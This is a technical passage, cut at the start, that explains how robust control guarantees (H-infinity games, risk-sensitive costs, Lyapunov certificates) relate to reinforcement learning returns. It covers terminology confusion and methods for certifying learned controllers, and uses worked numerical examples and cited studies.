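| Game with η = 2 | 1.00 | 2.08 | 1.77 | 0.56 |
| Game at its lowest η | 1.20 | 2.44 | 1.56 | 0.64 |

The middle controller's average cost is 6% higher than LQR's, and it tolerates about 20% more error. The last controller's average cost is 25% higher. In *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) add that a controller with the lowest possible η can in practice be too sensitive to model errors to use. This is possible because the theorem protects only against errors that enter where w does. Their method therefore fixes a somewhat higher η and minimises average cost subject to it.

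That combination is called mixed H2/H-infinity control, where H2 refers to the average cost under noise. *Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H-infinity Control* (Pai, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual approach for continuous time, in which the solution of one equation both proves the gain bound and gives an upper bound on the average cost. The discrete-time game above works the same way. Its P of 2.19 certifies a gain of at most 2 and an average cost of at most 2.19, and the actual values are 1.77 and 2.08.

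### Penalising the exponential of cost

Risk-sensitive control reaches the same controllers by a different route. Its noise is ordinary random noise, but it minimises

(2/β) log E[exp((β/2) × total cost)],

divided by the number of steps over a long run. The exponential gives very costly runs much more weight. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H-infinity Robustness Guarantee*, show that for small β the objective is approximately the mean cost plus β/4 times its variance, so β measures how much the engineer dislikes bad runs.

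The objective contains a hidden robustness requirement. If the noise is normally distributed with variance 1, the probability density of a noise sequence is proportional to exp(−½ Σ w²). To compute the expectation, one multiplies this by the exponential of the cost and integrates over all sequences. The product is the exponential of

(β/2) [Σ (x² + u²) − (1/β) Σ w²].

The bracketed expression is the score of the game with η² = 1/β. If some disturbance makes it positive, scaling that disturbance by ten multiplies the score by a hundred, and the integral diverges. The risk-sensitive cost can therefore stay finite over long runs only if the gain from w to (x, u) is below 1/√β. Zhang, Hu and Başar trace this requirement to work by Keith Glover and John Doyle in 1988.

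In the running example, β = 0.25 corresponds to η = 2, and the optimal gain is again 1.00. The LQR controller has the lowest average cost, but its gain from w to (x, u) is 2.15, so its risk-sensitive cost is infinite. A risk-neutral bound on expected return would not show this.

The link to robustness depends on the noise being normally distributed. If the noise were bounded, any stable linear loop would have a finite risk-sensitive cost for every β, so a finite cost would no longer certify a particular gain.

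These mixed problems also lack the barrier that protected the LQR search. Zhang, Hu and Başar prove that the cost can stay finite up to the edge of the robust set. In the running example with η = 2, the gain bound fails when k drops to 0.86, but the certified average cost there is only 2.64. A search that only lowers this cost could leave the robust set, so the algorithm itself has to prevent that.

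### One certificate for both

The most direct way to obtain both guarantees is to look for a single function V of the state, zero at the operating point and positive elsewhere, that falls at every step by at least the cost of that step:

V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) ≤ −ℓ(t), for every plant in the set,

where ℓ(t) is the running cost. If ℓ penalises every state, V is a Lyapunov function and every plant is stable. Adding the inequality over all steps makes the intermediate values of V cancel, which leaves

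ℓ(0) + ℓ(1) + ℓ(2) + … ≤ V(x(0)).

So the total cost is at most the value of V at the starting state. Engineers call this guaranteed-cost control. *Control Contraction Metrics and Universal Stabilizability* (2013) describes it as less demanding than exact optimal control, because the engineer accepts a conservative bound and minimises it.

In the running example, k = 0.7, a lies between 1.0 and 1.4, and the cost at each step is x² + u² = 1.49x². The slowest plant multiplies the lean by 0.7 at each step, so V = Px² works if P(1 − 0.49) ≥ 1.49, which gives P = 2.92. The total cost is therefore at most 2.92x(0)² on every plant, and the lean always dies out. This bound is only slightly larger than the earlier discounted bound of 2.67x(0)² with γ = 0.9, but it also proves stability. It remains valid if a changes at every step within its range.

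The game also produces such a certificate. With η = 2 and k = 1.00, every disturbance satisfies

2.19x(t+1)² ≤ 2.19x(t)² − (x² + u²) + 4w².

If the errors in a and b satisfy √(δ² + ε²) ≤ 0.25, then 4w² is at most a quarter of x² + u². That leaves at least three quarters of the running cost, so dividing by 0.75 gives V = 2.93x², which falls by at least the full running cost on all these plants. The resulting bound on the total cost, 2.93x(0)², is only about 1% above the true worst case for constant errors, 2.89x(0)².

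With many states, the inequality has to hold for infinitely many plants at once. *Optimal Guaranteed Cost Control of Discrete-Time Linear Systems subject to Structured Uncertainties* (2018) shows that, for the error structures it treats, this condition is equivalent to one matrix inequality with a few extra unknowns. Recorded data can replace a given uncertainty set. *Data-Driven Stochastic LQR Control with Probabilistic Guarantees and Uncertainty Refinement* (2026) solves one optimisation problem to obtain a controller, a proof of mean-square stability and an upper bound on the quadratic cost.

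The price is that one V must serve every plant. Consider a plant that follows either

x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂ and x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂

or the same equations with x₁ and x₂ exchanged. Each version is stable. But if the plant alternated between them, the state would eventually grow about 4.5 times every two steps, so no single V can fall on both. An engineer who knows that the plant never switches could prove stability for each version separately, and a common V would wrongly suggest that the controller has failed.

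### What each implication assumes

| Implication | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Finite total cost → stability | No discounting and no time limit; the cost penalises every motion that can grow; starting states vary in every direction |
| LQR optimum → gain and phase margins | Linear plant in continuous time; all states measured; no restriction on the controller; separate penalties if commands can vary separately; the error multiplies the command |
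| Stability → finite cost on one plant | Linear plant, or deviations that shrink exponentially; no lasting disturbance |
| Robust stability → one cost bound for the set | A closed, bounded range of fixed parameters, or a common gain bound |
| Bound in the H-infinity game → robust stability | The loop is stable without the error; the error enters where w does and has a gain below 1/η |
| Finite risk-sensitive cost → gain bound | Linear plant, quadratic cost and normally distributed noise |
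| Common V → stability and a cost bound | The inequality holds for every plant in the set, at every state the loop can reach; the cost penalises every state |

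## Why are the two guarantees often confused?

The two guarantees are easy to confuse because control theory and reinforcement learning use the same words for different properties. Robust reinforcement learning also adapted its central equation from robust control, but the changes removed its connection to stability.

### The same words

| Word | Usual meaning in robust control | Usual meaning in reinforcement learning |
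|---|---|---|
| Robust | Every plant in a set has a stated property, most often stability | The average return stays high when conditions change |
| Worst case | The plant or disturbance that comes closest to breaking that property | The plant or opponent that gives the lowest expected return |
| Performance | The loop follows commands and suppresses disturbances | The average return |
| Stable | The state returns to its operating point | Training converges, or gives similar results from different random starts |

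Even a single paper can use "stable" to describe both the controlled system and the training process. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) remark that few training runs on a simulated walker produce "stable walking policies". They also ask for a method that is "significantly more stable/robust" across runs and starting values. Their abstract says that the new method "improves training stability", meaning that training runs vary less, but a control engineer could easily read this as a claim about the walker. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues warn in one sentence that a badly chosen opponent can "destabilize the system" and "make the learning process unstable".

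Training can converge on a policy that makes the plant unstable. Brunke and colleagues write that a stable, convergent learning algorithm is necessary for a stable policy but does not guarantee one. In Song and colleagues' peg-pressing experiment, the learning curve looked steady while the share of test runs with large errors rose more than tenfold.

"Robust" is just as ambiguous. Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019), in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, note that it "can have very different meanings" and that control theorists often use it to mean robust stability. Pinto and colleagues call a policy robust if it generalises better to changed test settings. *Robust Reinforcement Learning: A Case Study in Linear Quadratic Regulation* examines when a learning algorithm is "robustly stable", meaning that small errors in its calculations do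 not drive its successive estimates far from the correct solution.

Teaching adds to the confusion. According to *Maximum Principles* (2026), a post from a graduate seminar on feedback and learning, machine-learning classes treat control as a special kind of optimisation problem. Students write down a model and a goal, then run a learning algorithm. This makes it easy to overlook stability, which Donti lists as a separate goal of control. The difference is also hard to see in the best-known example, LQR, which has both the lowest cost and good stability margins. Turchetta and colleagues point out that the two often conflict elsewhere, as they do in LQG.

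### From H-infinity control to a discounted reward

Morimoto and Doya (2000), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, start from robust control theory. They treat a modelling error as a disturbance, cite the small-gain theorem, and find the controller by solving the H-infinity game, in which an opponent is penalised η² for each unit of disturbance energy.

The learning version of this game replaces the squared error signal with a general reward and discounts future rewards. With either change, a bounded cost may no longer imply stability.

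The running example shows what discounting does to the game. Let the cost be x² + 20u² and let η be 6. Without discounting, the solution of the game is k = 0.91. The lean then shrinks to 0.29 of its size at each step, and the small-gain theorem guarantees stability for any error in a below 1/6. With a discount factor of 0.6, the game still has a solution, k = 0.175, but now the lean grows by 2.5% per step even if the opponent does nothing. The bound that survives, starting from rest, is

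Σ 0.6^t (x² + 20u²) ≤ 36 Σ 0.6^t w²,

where w is the disturbance. It limits discounted sums, so it allows slow growth without end.

Morimoto and Doya tested their method on a pendulum. Near the upright position, where the plant is almost linear, the learned controller nearly matched the one calculated from the equations, but learning had started from a controller already known to be stabilising. For the harder task of swinging the pendulum up from below, they trained policies with a weight of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01, then tested them at 3 kg and 0.3. The robust policy still swung the pendulum up. An ordinary learned policy failed, although it had needed fewer swings than the robust policy on the original pendulum. The paper gives no gain bound or stability proof for the swing-up controller, so the evidence for its robustness is this trial.

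Some researchers kept the stability analysis. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Static and Dynamic Stability*, Anderson, Young and colleagues ran a learning agent in parallel with an engineered controller. They applied the small-gain theorem and related tests to the agent's neural network, including its weight changes during learning.

### A learned opponent

Pinto and colleagues extended Morimoto and Doya's idea to deep neural networks. One network controls a simulated robot, while a second applies forces to chosen points, such as a walker's feet, and receives the negative of the robot's reward. The algorithm alternately trains each network while holding the other fixed.

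The paper describes the method as "inspired from" H-infinity control and says that it models the problem as H-infinity optimal control. The method does keep the min-max form and the treatment of model error as a disturbance. But the paper describes the aim of robust control as maximising the worst possible returns, which leaves out stability.

Pinto and colleagues' version of the H-infinity game does not keep the gain bound. In the original game, the opponent can apply any force but is penalized for the energy it uses, so the solution limits amplification for disturbances of every size. Pinto and colleagues instead limit the opponent's force. This matters because the effect of a model error usually grows with the state. In the running example, a gain of 0.21 multiplies the lean by 0.99 at each step. Starting from rest, an opponent limited to pushes of 0.001 can never move the lean beyond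 0.1, so it barely lowers the controller's score. But if the true value of *a* is 0.02 higher than modeled, the multiplier becomes 1.01 and the loop is unstable.

A score against a learned opponent does not prove a lower bound on return either, because training may have missed a more harmful opponent. The score shows only that the worst case is at least this bad.

### Training that destabilises the loop

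Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tested this alternating scheme on linear plants with quadratic costs. They restored the price on disturbance energy and used exact gradients, so sampling error played no part. One of their plants is

x(t+1) = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w,

where the controller tries to lower the sum of x² + u² − 2.07w² and the opponent tries to raise it.

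If the controller starts with u = 4.6x, the loop is stable without a disturbance, because the state shrinks to 0.63 of its size at each step. When the opponent is trained against this fixed controller, it learns to push the state outwards with w = −ℓx. The loop reaches the edge of instability at ℓ = 2.47, where the controller's cost is 22.2x² per step but the opponent's penalty is only 12.6x². The opponent's total gain therefore rises without limit as the loop approaches the edge, and its training drives the system unstable.

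A stronger starting controller, u = 6.6x, avoids this because the opponent now has a best reply, w = 2.56x, that leaves the loop stable. But when the controller trains against that fixed reply, its score credits it with the opponent's penalty, which is 13.6x² per step. Once the controller's gain falls below about 3.5, this credit exceeds the controller's own penalty, so a larger state improves its score. Training lowers the gain towards 2.92, where the loop becomes unstable. If the opponent then disappeared, the state would still grow by 38% per step.

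These examples show that a min-max objective does not by itself keep a loop stable during training, even on a plant with one state. Zhang and colleagues write that the literature on this kind of training seems to have overlooked the issue. The examples do not prove that the walkers of Pinto and colleagues were unstable, since scores cannot diverge in the same way with a limit on force and a fixed run length.

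They fix this by computing the opponent's best reply in full, updating the controller by one small step, and repeating. They prove that this converges to the solution of the game and keeps every intermediate controller robustly stable, provided that the first one is. To check the first controller, they compute an H-infinity norm, the gain from the disturbance, scaled by its penalty, to the pair (x, u). This norm must be below 1, so u = 4.6x fails at 1.33 and u = 6.6x passes at 0.95. If a stabilising controller fails, they adjust it to lower the norm before the adversarial training begins. This adjustment worked in their simulations, but they leave a proof for future work.

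Most later theory still deals with linear plants. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* studies convergence in the linear-quadratic case, using the equivalence between the game and risk-sensitive control. For plants that are hard to stabilise, Zhai and colleagues observe that a powerful opponent is easier to learn than a stable policy and can even make the policy less robust.

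### Average return plotted as robustness

To test robustness, Pinto and colleagues trained policies on robots with standard masses and friction, then plotted average reward against torso mass or the friction coefficient. In the captions, they describe these graphs as showing robustness. They also use the word in the captions of graphs that rank 50 policies trained from different random starts.

A more systematic example is *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022), which compared learned policies for balancing a pole on a cart. The safe-control-gym benchmark comes from the research group behind Brunke and colleagues' review. The tests added noise, steps, impulses and periodic waves to the forces on the pole, the commands or the measurements. Each policy's score was its negative quadratic cost per step, averaged over 25 runs of at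 most 250 steps.

Glossop found that the soft actor-critic algorithm sometimes scored higher under strong disturbances because it failed sooner, which left fewer steps in which to accumulate cost. The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose the system starts at rest under a steady disturbance of 1, the cost is x² + u², and a run ends when the lean passes 3. A controller with k = 0.7 keeps the lean at or below 2 for all 250 steps, at an average cost of 5.9 per step. A controller that does nothing fails on the third step, but its average cost is only 4.8 per step, so it scores better.

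The comparison named plain PPO the "most robust" algorithm, ahead of two methods that train against opponents, because it had the highest reward most often. This result is useful for the disturbances tested, but the tests left out changes to the cart and pole themselves, which are the errors a stability margin covers.

Plots against a changed mass do vary the plant, and they have real strengths. They include actuator limits and nonlinear motion, and if the robot falls at some mass, that is a genuine counterexample. However, they test only the masses and starting states that someone chose, and the return may not change visibly where stability ends. In the running example with k = 0.7, γ = 0.9 and a cost of x² + u², the loop becomes unstable at a = 1.7:

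| True value of a | Return from a lean of 1 | Does the lean die out? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.69 | −12.6 | Yes |
| 1.70 | −14.9 | No, it stays at 1 |
| 1.71 | −18.2 | No, it grows by 1% per step |

A plot of these returns is a smooth curve with no visible change at the stability boundary. Watching the state for 250 steps may not reveal the instability either, because a deviation of 0.001 that grows by 1% per step reaches only 0.012 in that time.

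Turchetta and colleagues measure robustness separately from return. They estimate a learned controller's gain margin and delay margin without a model by multiplying its commands by a factor, or delaying its measurements, and searching for the point at which the system fails. They then look for controllers with the best trade-offs between margin and return. They tested the method on a real pendulum mounted on a rotating arm. Because the estimates come from a limited number of finite experiments, they do not prove that a controller has those margins.

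### A stability proof read as safety

Engineers can make the opposite mistake and read a stability certificate as proof that a machine is safe or works well. The vocabulary makes this mistake easier too. Brunke and colleagues list stability guarantees among the safety constraints, next to limits on the state and the command, and grade methods by "safety level". One group of methods, demonstrated on a drone, reaches the middle level by guaranteeing stability with high probability. The review adds that these methods ignore limits on the state and command. A reader who saw only the grade might wrongly think the drone was safe to fly beside a wall.

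A certificate also gives little information about how well a controller performs, as the running example showed for values of a just below 1.7. According to the review, guaranteeing stability for the worst case usually gives poor performance.

Ben Recht (2026), in *At least it's an ethos?*, complains more broadly that optimal control gives "a false sense of interpretability and rigor". He calls the LQR gain margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion", because they can vanish once the controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements. The theorem is correct, and the illusion comes from applying it to a loop that doesn't meet its assumptions. Recht argues that real robustness comes from engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programmes.

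Slides for the talk *What do we know about learning and the Linear Quadratic Regulator?* by Matni, Dean and colleagues avoid both mistakes by listing stability, performance, robustness and safety as separate properties that data-driven methods need to guarantee.

### The driver and the engineer

*The driver and the engineer* (Bernat, Chen and colleagues, 2020) argues that reinforcement learning and robust control have different jobs. It compares reinforcement learning to a Formula One driver, who gets the most out of the car, and robust control to the team's engineer, who works out what any driver could achieve with the car, improves its design, and finds the cause when something goes wrong. The paper also argues that robust control may already have influenced the design of plants, including the choice of sensors and actuators, more than the design of controllers.

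Their example is a plant with two states and one command:

x₁(t+1) = (1 + α)x₁ + u + w₁

x₂(t+1) = x₂ + u + w₂

The command pushes both states equally, so it affects the difference between them only through the term αx₁. If α is zero, no controller can influence that difference, and the noise makes it wander further and further from zero. If α is large, x₁ grows very fast. The lowest possible cost is therefore about ten times higher at α = 0.02 and at α = 8 than at α = 0.6.

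Bernat and colleagues tried two learning methods. One adjusted the controller directly from its costs, without a model. The other estimated the plant from data and calculated the best controller for that estimate. With enough data, both came close to the lowest possible cost. But at α = 0.02 even the lowest possible cost is high, and an engineer who saw only the learned controller's cost might attribute it to the algorithm when the plant was the cause. The estimated model can reveal the cause because it shows how weakly the command affects the difference, but the model-free method doesn't provide this information.

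The estimated model can also make unstable controllers look best. With little data at α = 0.02, it often predicted a cost lower than any controller can achieve, and most of the controllers that turned out to be unstable had such predictions. An engineer who ranked the controllers by predicted return would have picked an unstable one.

The division of labour is less clear in practice, since much robust control research is about designing controllers, as the paper acknowledges. It also calls the study a tentative exploration that depends on a linear plant with every state measured. In *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, Xu, Lee and colleagues study the harder case of controllers that learn from camera images, and ask whether control theory's measures of difficulty predict how well these controllers perform.

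### The case for one word

There are good reasons to keep using "robust" in both fields. The textbook definition by Doyle and colleagues fits both kinds of theorem, and Brunke and colleagues want a common vocabulary so that the two communities can use each other's results. For example, Zhang, Hu and Başar could diagnose adversarial training with an H-infinity norm because they recognised the training as a game that control theorists had already solved.

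For some plants, the two traditions study special cases of the same problem. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) studies a linear plant disturbed by both random noise and an opponent. This problem becomes LQR without the opponent and H-infinity control without the noise, a connection that separate terms would hide.

But these links depend on linear plants and undiscounted quadratic costs, and most learned policies are trained with neither. For these policies, "robust" is clear only if the writer also names the property and the set of plants. Control engineers already name the property when they distinguish robust stability from robust performance. A paper on walking robots could similarly claim a robust average return for torso masses between 3 and 5 kg, so that readers don't mistake the claim for a proof that the robot stays upright.

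## Can a learned controller carry both guarantees?

A learned controller can have a proof of stability and still earn a better average return than a classical robust controller. Few designs also have a proven bound on that return. Most have a stability proof and a return measured in simulation, and nearly all of these start from a linear controller designed by classical methods.

### Correcting the network's commands

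Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies*, let a neural network propose each command and correct the proposal if it might let the state grow. Their plants obey

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Gw, with |w| ≤ |Cx + Du|,

where w stands for everything the linear model gets wrong. The engineer has to know the matrices, which limit how large the error can be for a given state and command.

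A semidefinite programme, which is a convex optimisation problem over matrices, then finds a linear controller and a quadratic Lyapunov function V. Under that controller, V falls at a chosen exponential rate for every permitted w. At each state, the computer works out the set of commands that would make V fall at that rate even in the worst case. This set is never empty, because it always includes the linear controller's command. The last step, projection, replaces the network's proposed command with the nearest one in the set.

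In the running example, suppose that a lies between 1.0 and 1.4, that V = x², and that the lean must shrink to at most 0.7 of its previous size at every step. The command must then lie between −1.7x and −0.7x. If the network proposes −1.0x, the projection leaves it unchanged, but it would change a proposal of −0.2x to −0.7x. The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it also holds during training.

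A stricter requirement gives the network a narrower range of commands to choose from. If the lean had to shrink to 0.2 of its size, the only permitted command would be −1.2x, and the network would have no influence.

The permitted range also bounds the cost. The cost per step is x² + u², which is at most (1 + 1.7²)x² = 3.89x², and the squared leans add up to at most x(0)²/(1 − 0.49). The total cost is therefore at most 7.6x(0)² for any network, trained or not. The bound for the fixed gain k = 0.7 is 2.92x(0)², so allowing the controller to learn weakens the guarantee on return.

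Projection can also repair the policies that discounting makes unstable. With a cost of x² + 20u² and γ = 0.6, the optimal command for a = 1.2 was −0.136x, and the lean grew. To make the lean shrink by at least 1% per step for every a up to 1.4, the projection changes this command to −0.41x. The discounted cost at a = 1.2 then rises by 63%, from 4.27x(0)² to 6.97x(0)². Nearly all of this increase is unavoidable with a fixed gain, because the gain must exceed 0.4 to stabilise the plant with a = 1.4.

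Donti and colleagues trained policies on five simulated plants, using PPO with and without projection. They then attacked each controller with disturbances chosen to raise its cost while respecting the assumed error bound. Each cell gives the average cost under normal conditions and then under attack:

| Plant | PPO | Robust linear controller | PPO with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random plant, error independent of command | 21 / unstable | 253 / 1,009 | 33 / 2,321 |
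| Random plant, error depends on command | 82 / unstable | 199 / 1,900 | 80 / 1,669 |
| Pole on a cart | 7.2 / 172 | 10.2 / 42 | 8.4 / 16 |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 7.7 / 138 | 13.8 / 65 | 8.3 / 27 |
| Small power grid | 0.61 / unstable | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.61 / 8.91 |

Under normal conditions, PPO with projection had a cost 16% to 87% lower than the robust linear controller's. Compared with plain PPO, its cost ranged from 2% lower to 57% higher. Projection hurt a planner that knew the true dynamics much more, raising its cost on the drone from 2.5 to 11.0. Controllers trained with Pinto and colleagues' adversarial method did well under normal conditions but became unstable under attack on both random plants.

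The attacks never destabilised the projected policies, but they raised the cost to nine times that of the robust linear controller on the power grid, and to more than twice on one random plant. One possible reason is that the proof requires V to fall but does not directly limit control effort. Where the error does not depend on the command, any strong enough command in the right direction passes the test.

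The method also assumes the controller measures the whole state. For the pole and the drone, the error bound holds only near the operating point, so the runs had to start close enough for V to keep the state inside that region.

### Searching only among stabilising controllers

An engineer can also build the policy so that every choice of weights gives a stable loop. Friedrich and Buss, cited by Donti and colleagues, applied this idea to robot learning in 2017. In the running example, one such policy sets the command to u = −0.7x + v, where the network supplies v. At each step the controller compares the lean it measures with the lean its model predicted, and the network receives only the differences.

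If a is exactly 1.2, these differences consist entirely of outside disturbances, which the network cannot affect. There is then no feedback through the network, so it cannot destabilise the plant as long as its own gain is finite. If a is wrong by δ, the differences also contain δx, and the network does become part of a loop. The designed loop has a gain of 2, so by the small-gain theorem a network with a gain of at most q is safe if

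2(1 + q)|δ| < 1.

With q = 1, the loop tolerates any error smaller than 0.25 in a. Without the network it tolerated errors up to 0.5, so the engineer has given up half the tolerance for the chance of a better return.

### Limiting the slopes of the network

Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning*, limit how sharply the network's commands may change with its inputs, without altering the commands themselves. Their plant has a stable linear part and a nonlinear part within known limits. If the plant is not already stable, a simple linear controller must stabilise it first. The engineer sets upper and lower limits on the slope of each command with respect to each measurement, then uses a semidefinite programme to search for a quadratic function of the state that proves the gain from exploration noise to the measurements is finite. If the search succeeds, the proof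 covers every policy within the slope limits, so the network can keep learning without a new proof.

Suppose the controller in the running example is u = −0.7x + π(x), where π is a network that outputs zero at x = 0. The loop then multiplies the lean by 0.5 plus some slope of π. If the slope can have either sign, its size must stay below 0.5. If the engineer knows that the slope is never positive, it can be as steep as almost −1.5, so many more policies can be certified.

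In both simulations, the certified limit on the slopes rose as the test included more detail. In one, four aircraft flew in formation, each seeing only its distance from its neighbours. A test based on the network's overall gain certified slopes of up to 0.8. Including which aircraft sees which distance raised the limit to 1.2, and adding the signs of the slopes raised it to 2.5. In the other simulation, of the 39-bus New England power grid, the corresponding limits were 0.4, 0.6 and 1.1.

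Jin and Lavaei inferred the signs from the slopes they observed during training, but their theorem requires the limits to hold for every possible input. The largest figures are therefore rigorous only if something enforces the signs for inputs that the training runs never reached. The grid certificate also assumes that the voltage angles of connected generators differ by no more than 60 degrees.

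The certified policies had a 30% lower cost than the original linear controller in the formation task (41.0 against 58.3) and a 53% lower cost on the grid (23.9 against 50.8). A policy without slope limits did slightly better on the grid at first, but after about 500 iterations its performance began to fall while its slopes kept growing, and it eventually destabilised the grid. The limits prevented this instability, though they slightly reduced peak performance.

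### Checking a learned Lyapunov function

Quadratic Lyapunov functions suit plants that are nearly linear. For strongly nonlinear plants, several groups train a second neural network to serve as V, then use a solver to prove that V decreases everywhere in a region. According to *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025), one reason to use networks is that semidefinite methods become infeasible for plants with many states or complicated equations.

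In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) train a controller network and a network for the Lyapunov function V in three phases, because training both together from random weights often fails. They first train the controller to imitate an LQR controller, then train the other network to learn a V that decreases under that controller. Finally, they train both together while searching for states at which V increases and adding those states to the training data.

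The solver then has to cover the states in between. It divides the region into boxes and computes an upper limit on the change in V over each box. To compute this limit, it replaces the plant's curved equations with straight-line bounds above and below them. The limit may therefore be too high but never too low, so if it is negative in every box, V falls throughout the region.

Even then, a state could jump out of the region in one step. Suppose the solver has checked all leans up to 1, no single step from there can take the lean beyond 1.2, and V is at least 0.8 for leans between 1 and 1.2. A state that starts in the checked region with V below 0.8 can never leave, because leaving would require V to rise to at least 0.8, so the certificate covers these starting states.

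The proof has one gap, close to the target, where V falls so little per step that the solver cannot reliably tell a decrease from an increase. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore leave out a small neighbourhood of the target. The proof can then show at most that the state gets close to the target and stays close, which engineers call practical stability.

*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) closes the gap for a simulated system with three state variables, in which a magnet holds up an iron ball. Near the target, the paper relies on the linearised loop, whose eigenvalues all have real parts below −7.4, so small deviations die out. Over the rest of the region, the solver dReal proves that V falls.

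*Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (Quartz, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves that reinforcement learning typically guarantees only practical stability, and reports persistent oscillation around the target. Its algorithm estimates a linear model from data near the target, calculates the LQR gain for that model, and penalises the network when its slope at the target differs from that gain. After training, the network's output at the target is subtracted so that the command there is exactly zero. A solver then verified that the resulting policies stabilise their simulated plants.

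*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) verified controllers for a pendulum and for two- and three-dimensional quadrotors (drones with four rotors). These controllers outperformed an LQR baseline. The three-dimensional quadrotor, with twelve state variables, is still the largest plant among these verified examples. The 2026 papers verified controllers for smaller plants, namely the levitated ball, a pendulum and a path-following vehicle.

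Verification usually covers a single model, so it does not by itself give robust stability. Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, train for robustness to model error and combine the Lyapunov function with a barrier function, which keeps the state out of forbidden regions. In simulation, their controllers matched or exceeded robust model-predictive control, which replans at every step, with about a tenth of the computation.

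### The lowest average cost among stable loops

The methods so far prove stability and rely on training for the return. For linear plants with quadratic costs, an engineer can put both into one optimisation problem. In *Learning convex bounds for linear quadratic control policy synthesis*, Umenberger and Schön (2018) use a few recorded runs of an unknown plant to calculate how probable each possible plant is. They then draw about a hundred plants from the most probable 95% and search for the single gain that minimises the average cost over the sample. The gain has to stabilise every sampled plant to keep that average finite. The same is true with random perturbation in training, but here the spread of plants comes from data.

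The exact problem is not convex because it contains the inverse of an unknown matrix X, so the method replaces the inverse with its tangent at the current solution. If X were a single positive number, the tangent to 1/X at X = 2 would be 1 − X/4, which never exceeds 1/X and equals it at X = 2. The resulting problem is convex, and its cost is never below the true cost and equals it at the current controller. Repeatedly solving this problem and taking a new tangent at the solution can therefore never raise the true average cost.

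Stability of every sampled plant does not guarantee stability of the plants between them. The two-version plant from the section on implications shows this well. Each version is stable, but the plant halfway between them obeys

x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁ + x₂ and x₂(t+1) = x₁ + 0.5x₂,

and if x₁ = x₂, both grow by 50% per step. Umenberger and Schön prove that this cannot happen if a single quadratic V falls on every sampled plant. They can add that requirement to their method, as guaranteed-cost design does, but the cost goes up.

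Without the extra requirement, each controller was tested on 5,000 new plants from the same 95% region. The table shows the median share of these plants that each controller failed to stabilise.

| Number of states | LQR for the single best estimate | Worst-case design | Lowest average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 0% | 0.10% |
| 6 | 58% | 0% | 0.18% |
| 9 | 82% | 0% | 0.24% |
| 12 | 94% | 0%, but no controller in 46% of cases | 0.27% |

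With three states, the lowest-average-cost method also had a significantly lower cost on the true plant than the worst-case design. An engineer with a twelve-state plant and little data has to choose between looking for a proof that may not exist and using a controller that very probably works.

They also balanced a real pendulum on a rotating arm. Each recorded run ended when the pendulum had fallen 20 degrees from upright, after at most five seconds. With very few runs, their method found a controller that balanced the pendulum, while the competing robust methods found none.

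### Keeping the gain bound during learning

In mixed H2/H-infinity design, a search that only lowers the average cost can violate the gain limit. Zhang, Hu and Başar showed in 2019 that certain search directions automatically keep the controller within the limit, a property they call implicit regularisation.

The running example, with a gain limit of 2, shows why. For a controller with gain k, let P be the smallest solution of

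P = 1 + k² + P̃(1.2 − k)², where P̃ = 4P/(4 − P).

If P is between 0 and 4, it certifies a gain of at most 2 and an average cost of at most P. With P̃ held fixed, the right-hand side is smallest at k = 1.2P̃/(1 + P̃). Its value there is no larger than the old P, so the old P still certifies the new controller. The old P also certifies a controller that moves only part of the way to this k, because the right-hand side is an upward-opening parabola in k.

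The search starts at k = 0.90, where P is 2.29, and the first step moves the gain to 1.01. The second step moves it to 1.00, where P reaches its minimum of 2.19. The certificate holds at every step, although the search starts close to 0.86, the gain at which it would fail. The final controller is the same one that the H-infinity game with η = 2 produced, so it has both guarantees.

This argument uses the exact plant. If the algorithm estimates P̃ from recorded runs, the new gain is only approximately the best one, and the estimation error must be small enough that the inequality still holds.

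### Estimating stability from recorded runs

All these proofs need a model or a bound on its error. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, try to do without either. Their algorithm, L-REINFORCE, trains a policy and a function L of the state, using M recorded runs of T steps each. For every step it computes

L(next state) − L(current state) + α₃c,

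where c is the squared distance from the target, capped at a value C, and α₃ is a small positive number. L itself may not exceed α₂c. If the average of this quantity over all the steps is at most −ε, and the runs are long enough, their theorem says that the expected squared distance from the target goes to zero, with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−2M[(ε − 2b₁T^(θ−1))/b₂]²).

Here b₁ = (α₂ + α₃)C and b₂ = (2α₂ + α₃)C, and θ, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the plant settles into its long-run behaviour.

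This probability describes how likely it is that the recorded runs were misleading, since a given controller on a given plant is either stable or not. It is not the share of runs in which the pole stays up, and it does not refer to a set of plants. For this reading to be valid, the engineer also has to record new runs after fixing the policy and L, because both were fitted to the old ones.

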